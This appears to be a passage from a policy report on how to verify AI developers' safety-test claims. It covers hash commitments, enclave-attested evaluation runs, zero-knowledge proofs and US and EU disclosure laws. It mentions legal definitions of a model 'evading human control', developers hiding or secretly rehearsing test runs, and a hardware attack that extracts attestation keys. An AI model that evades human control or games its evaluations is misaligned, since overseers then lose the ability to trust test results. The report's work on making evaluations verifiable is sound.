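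Hiding a test run is harder if the developer commits beforehand to a plan that includes the number of runs, because an auditor would then notice a missing one. The plan could include what Vishwarupe and colleagues call a claim inventory, a list of each safety claim and the material needed to check it. But a developer that has the test questions can still try them in secret before committing to a plan.

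A commitment would also have helped with the dispute over OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI didn't explain to METR how it had registered its internal thresholds in advance. With a timestamped hash of the thresholds, OpenAI could have kept them private and still proved to an auditor later that it hadn't changed them after seeing the results. The gpt-oss model card contains no such hash.

### Attested runs in secure hardware

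Secure hardware can show that a particular program produced a result. Some processors can run software in an enclave, a protected area whose memory the computer's owner can't read. The chip hashes the software in the enclave and signs that hash with a key from the manufacturer. The signed statement, called an attestation, lets someone elsewhere check which software is running.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed running AI safety tests in enclaves, and they built a prototype that ran benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model. In a typical arrangement, the developer and the evaluator first agree on the code. The developer then sends encrypted weights and the evaluator sends encrypted questions, which the enclave can decrypt only after both sides have checked its attestation. The signed record links the score to hashes of the weights, questions and code.

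The evaluator can also supply a new random number at the start of the test. If that number appears in the signed record, the run must have happened after the evaluator chose it, and a timestamp on the record gives the latest date the run could have taken place.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, meaning that the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights. It worked with AVERI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. According to MINT Research, the test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave on a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, using unused prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate safety test. A similar OpenMined demonstration in 2024 used the tiny model GPT-2 and five rows of data.

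AVERI decrypted and marked the answers and gave Google a confidential report. The pilot showed that the method works, but it gave the public no evidence about Gemini's safety because nobody published the model's score.

The technical report on the pilot puts the extra computing cost at under 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements of the H100. Legal agreements and code review were the larger expense. It also describes several points where the evaluator had to trust Google:

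- Google's code was too complex to rewrite entirely with public components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it.
- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build includes private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, the TEE.fail paper showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. A developer that runs the enclave in its own data centre has physical access, so the evaluator should choose who hosts it.

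An attested run can solve the problem of hidden runs if the evaluator keeps the questions encrypted until the agreed test begins, because the developer then can't practise on them. But attestation can't make up for a poor test, since an enclave will certify a low score even when a weak scaffold caused it.

For an open-weight model, an enclave is most useful before release, when the weights are still secret. After release, the evaluator can run its private questions on its own computers without showing them to anyone.

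### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret data used in it. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applies this to AI testing. The developer commits to its weights, converts the model into a set of equations, runs the test, and produces a short proof that the committed weights gave the reported answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

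Readers have to trust the cryptography and check that the equations correctly describe the model and the test, but they don't have to trust the developer's hardware. Some systems also depend on somebody destroying a secret used during set-up.

These proofs take a great deal of computing. South and colleagues demonstrated theirs on models far smaller than today's leading language models. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one complete pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. If a WMDP biology question took one such pass, with the model choosing the most probable letter, all 1,273 questions could take

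1,273 × 15 minutes ≈ 318 hours

or about 13 days on one machine. A model that reasons at length before answering would need far more. gpt-oss-120b also has nine times as many parameters.

A zero-knowledge proof is more useful for an open-weight model when the test questions are secret. Once the weights are public, there is no value in hiding them, and anyone with the questions can rerun the test. Meta, for example, could in principle prove Muse Glimmer's score on its 44 private attacker tasks without revealing the tasks. It would also have to prove that the judge model had marked the answers correctly, and readers still couldn't tell whether the tasks were any good. Because Meta could produce the proof at any time, the proof would also need a timestamp to show that it predates the release.

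| Method | What it proves | What readers must trust | Extra cost | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The records existed by a certain date and haven't changed | The timestamping service, and an auditor for the secret files | Very little computing | Files of any size |
| Attested run | Approved software ran the test on particular weights | The chip maker, the host, and whoever reviewed the code | Under 5% more computing on an H100, plus legal work and code review | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on one graphics processor |
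| Zero-knowledge proof | Particular weights gave the reported answers | The cryptography and the equations that represent the model | Up to 15 minutes for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model | 13 billion parameters, in *zkLLM* |

The weights of gpt-oss-120b would fit on the single 80-gigabyte processor that the Gemini pilot used. Kimi K3's weights would need at least 18 of these processors, even at four bits per parameter. The team behind the pilot still describes encrypted clusters of that kind as its next goal. One ordinary computer could produce a hash commitment for K3 in a few hours at most.

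## Laws that require disclosure and penalise false statements

The laws below mostly require developers of very large models to disclose something about their tests, and they penalise some false statements. None of them requires a hash commitment, an attested run or a zero-knowledge proof. The table shows the laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Who it covers | What they disclose, and to whom | Must an outsider check? | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
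|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Test records to the EU's AI Office on request | Not under the Act; usually under its voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Risk framework and summaries of test results, to the public | No | $1 million per violation |
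| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As California, for models in New York | As California, plus an ownership statement to the state | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | As California | As California, plus a redacted audit report to the public | Yes, every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
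| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Their qualifications and methods, to the state | No, but they regulate who may check | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce any risks it finds. It must also keep records of its tests and results, which the European Commission's AI Office can demand. The Act doesn't require the developer to publish the results.

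Developers of open-source models get only a partial exemption. If they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, they don't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk get no exemption. Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't qualify, because it requires the largest companies to ask for separate permission.

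Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those who sign its safety chapter must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put the model on the market, or an interim version if they need a short delay. The public gets at most a summary. The full report explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable, describes its evaluations, and includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to check a score, but they would show an official what kind of answers the score was based on.

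Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code puts more weight on safeguards and documentation before release for open-weight models, because developers can't easily monitor them afterwards. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the Code.

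The Commission can fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A false statement in a public model card falls mainly under consumer law.

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026 and has no open-source exemption. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the law defines that term to include making a model available for copying or modification.

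Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, but the basic report covers only matters such as languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A model card can serve as the report. The law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, so a rating such as "moderate or lower", with a sentence about the tests, might be enough.

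The threshold leaves out many well-known models. Meta reported 7.38 million processor hours for Llama 4. At the theoretical peak speed of the chips it used, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, training Scout and Maverick together would have taken at most

7.38 million × 3,600 × 2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about half the threshold. Meta could publish the same vague card today without breaking SB 53, unless the law also counts the computing used to train a larger model that helped train Maverick.

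The law bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

A developer of a frontier model might claim that it tested for biological-weapons uplift before release, that the model scored 38%, and that the model therefore adds no significant risk. The exception would hardly protect the developer if it never ran the test, or knew that it ran the test a week after release. If it honestly ran an easy test and drew too strong a conclusion, a court might find the statement reasonable, since experts disagree about what such scores mean. The ban therefore deters developers from inventing a test or a score more than it deters them from overstating what a real score shows.

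SB 53's ban on false statements covers every frontier developer, but the penalty applies only to those above the revenue threshold. Legislators added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million before passing the bill, according to the California State Assembly. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments, so they can't avoid the subject completely, but smaller developers can leave it out of their reports.

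Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Attorney General might therefore be able to check a disputed claim long after release, but ordinary readers couldn't.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Large developers must also file details of their ownership with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can add publication requirements by regulation, so it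 could require more detail about tests without a new law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual independent audit, which California and New York do not, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duties to publish a risk framework and hire an auditor begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

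The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor must check compliance with the section of the Act that bans false statements, so the audit should cover whether the developer's published safety claims were true. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to rerun any test or examine the weights, and the developer can insist that the auditor read documents on its premises without copying them. An auditor who saw dated test logs could still compare them with the release date. An annual audit may come months after release, too late to stop an open-weight model from spreading.

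Illinois also requires large developers to provide their summaries of test results in a machine-readable format, to make claims easier to verify. The format would help outsiders compare many models, provided the summaries contain numbers.

### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register and, from January 2029, bars unregistered people from carrying out "covered" AI audits. These audits assess internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A researcher who reruns WMDP on downloaded weights probably isn't conducting such an audit, so wouldn't have to register.

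According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, registered auditors can't review their own earlier work and must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years. Each report must describe the limits of the audit and whether the company followed its own safety standards. SB 813 adds a voluntary, state-approved status for "independent verification organizations". In a lawsuit against a developer over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, which gives developers some reason to pay for one.

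OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered officials to move faster, with deadlines of 1 May 2027 for publishing the criteria for approved organisations and 1 December for completing key work on the register (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*).

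Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that on 18 November Newsom released proposals for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing during training and deployment, and a power to order a model's immediate shutdown. These proposals aren't yet law. Independent testing before release would suit open-weight models well, but a shutdown order would reach only a company's own service, not downloaded copies.

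### The hazards these laws leave out

The three state laws on frontier developers define catastrophic risk the same way. The model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading human control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The list omits explosives and help for a human hacker who stays in charge of the attack.

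The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as an LLM). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by showing that a rival's open model gives the same answers. OpenAI and Meta both relied on comparisons with existing open models to argue that their releases added little risk.

The EU Code requires signatories to assess risks from CBRN weapons, cyber-offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Neither the Code nor the state laws name child safety as a category, so a false claim about child-safety testing would usually fall outside the bans on false statements about catastrophic risk. California covers child safety in separate laws on companion chatbots and AI-generated CSAM, which TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* describes.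 Criminal law also restricts child-safety testing.

### Consumer-protection law

Consumer law can cover claims that the AI laws do not. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A company also needs a reasonable basis for its factual claims, and if it says tests support a claim, it should have those tests. These rules apply to models of any size, and to claims about child safety as well as weapons.

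In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support. A developer that invented a safety score for a model card would be making a similar claim.

It is harder to establish whether the claim affected anyone's choice. A company choosing a model for a children's app might well rely on a child-safety result, but somebody who downloads a model to summarise documents may not care whether its developer tested it for help with nerve agents, even though the public does. The FTC also can't usually fine a company for a first deceptive claim, although it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

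### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a test never took place. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation of the law to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. Illinois has similar protections, but the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

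These protections cover only employees, so an outside evaluator such as METR, which reviewed OpenAI's work under a nondisclosure agreement, would have to rely on other law. EU whistleblower rules also protect contractors who report breaches of the AI Act. California keeps whistleblowers' reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous, combined information about them. A report might therefore lead to a prosecution without readers of the model card learning which claim was in doubt.

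### The US government's private review

The Trump administration also runs a voluntary safety review of AI models, about which little is public. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and the Little Tech Association campaigned against restrictions on them. The government can still test open-weight models after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

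MacCarthy argues that a developer's business decision to publish a model's weights doesn't remove the model's risks. The usual objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He replies that people can also undo a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or training another model on its outputs. This reply isn't very strong, because the company hosting a closed model can refuse a suspicious training job or close an account. A better answer is that reviewers could test altered weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

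If a model fails, the government also needs a way to keep it off the market. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy points out that a ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. That could matter for Kimi K3, which most people can't run without a hosting company, but much less for Muse Glimmer, which runs on one consumer graphics card.

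Review before release avoids this problem if the developer cooperates. MacCarthy wants to make compliance a condition of access to the US market, which would give foreign developers a reason to take part. Readers of a model card would benefit only if the government published its findings.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta says Muse Glimmer isn't "Frontier AI" under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. An earlier framework from Meta (2025) also covered only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. State law uses the amount of computing instead, so Meta's label doesn't decide whether the law applies. A common estimate of the operations C needed for training is

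C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. With 30 billion parameters, Glimmer would reach California's threshold only after about

10²⁶ / (6 × 3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 556 trillion tokens

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so Glimmer is almost certainly below the threshold if only its own training counts. It is probably also below the EU threshold, which it would reach at about 56 trillion tokens.

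The main uncertainty is how much of the computing behind Muse Spark, the larger model from which Meta distilled Glimmer, counts towards Glimmer's total. SB 53 doesn't make clear whether any of it does. The EU Act's preamble includes computing used to generate synthetic training data, which could raise Glimmer's total under that Act, but it doesn't settle whether the computing used to train Muse Spark also counts.

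If Glimmer is below both thresholds, Meta probably had no duty under SB 53 or the EU Act to test it for weapons or cyber risk. In the EU, Glimmer's permissive licence should mean that Meta only has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Meta's statements about Glimmer could still matter under SB 53. Meta based Glimmer's cyber rating on Muse Spark's. If Muse Spark is above the threshold, a knowingly false statement about Muse Spark's risk would break the law. A false claim that Glimmer falls outside the company's framework might also count as a misleading statement about compliance. Nobody appears to have shown that either statement is false.

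### Kimi K3 in the EU

The EU Act applies to developers outside Europe who put a model on the EU market, even for free, and the Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as doing so. Whether Moonshot AI has the heavier duties for Kimi K3 depends on how much computing it used to train the model. Large models often use only a small share of their parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, K3 would cross the EU threshold if it used more than about 56 billion parameters per token, or 2% of its 2.8 trillion. It would need to use about 556 billion to cross California's threshold.

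K3 may therefore count as a model with systemic risk under EU law without being a frontier model under California's. If so, the open-source exemption wouldn't apply, and Moonshot would have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU, evaluate the model, and report serious incidents. Moonshot could argue that K3 poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but the Commission would decide. Moonshot would have promised a Model Report and outside evaluation only if it signed the Code. Otherwise, it would have to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

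It is less clear what the Commission could do if Moonshot refused. It can impose a fine, but it could have difficulty collecting from a company with few assets in Europe. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but this would have little effect on copies that users already have. Someone who removes K3's safeguards would rarely become responsible as a developer under the Act, because the Commission's guidelines generally assign that responsibility only when a modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

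### Enforcement so far

Of the AI laws in the table, only the EU Act and SB 53 could have led to a penalty for a developer's false safety claim by December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force. The Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under the EU Act, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as Meta's Llama 4, into compliance. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53.
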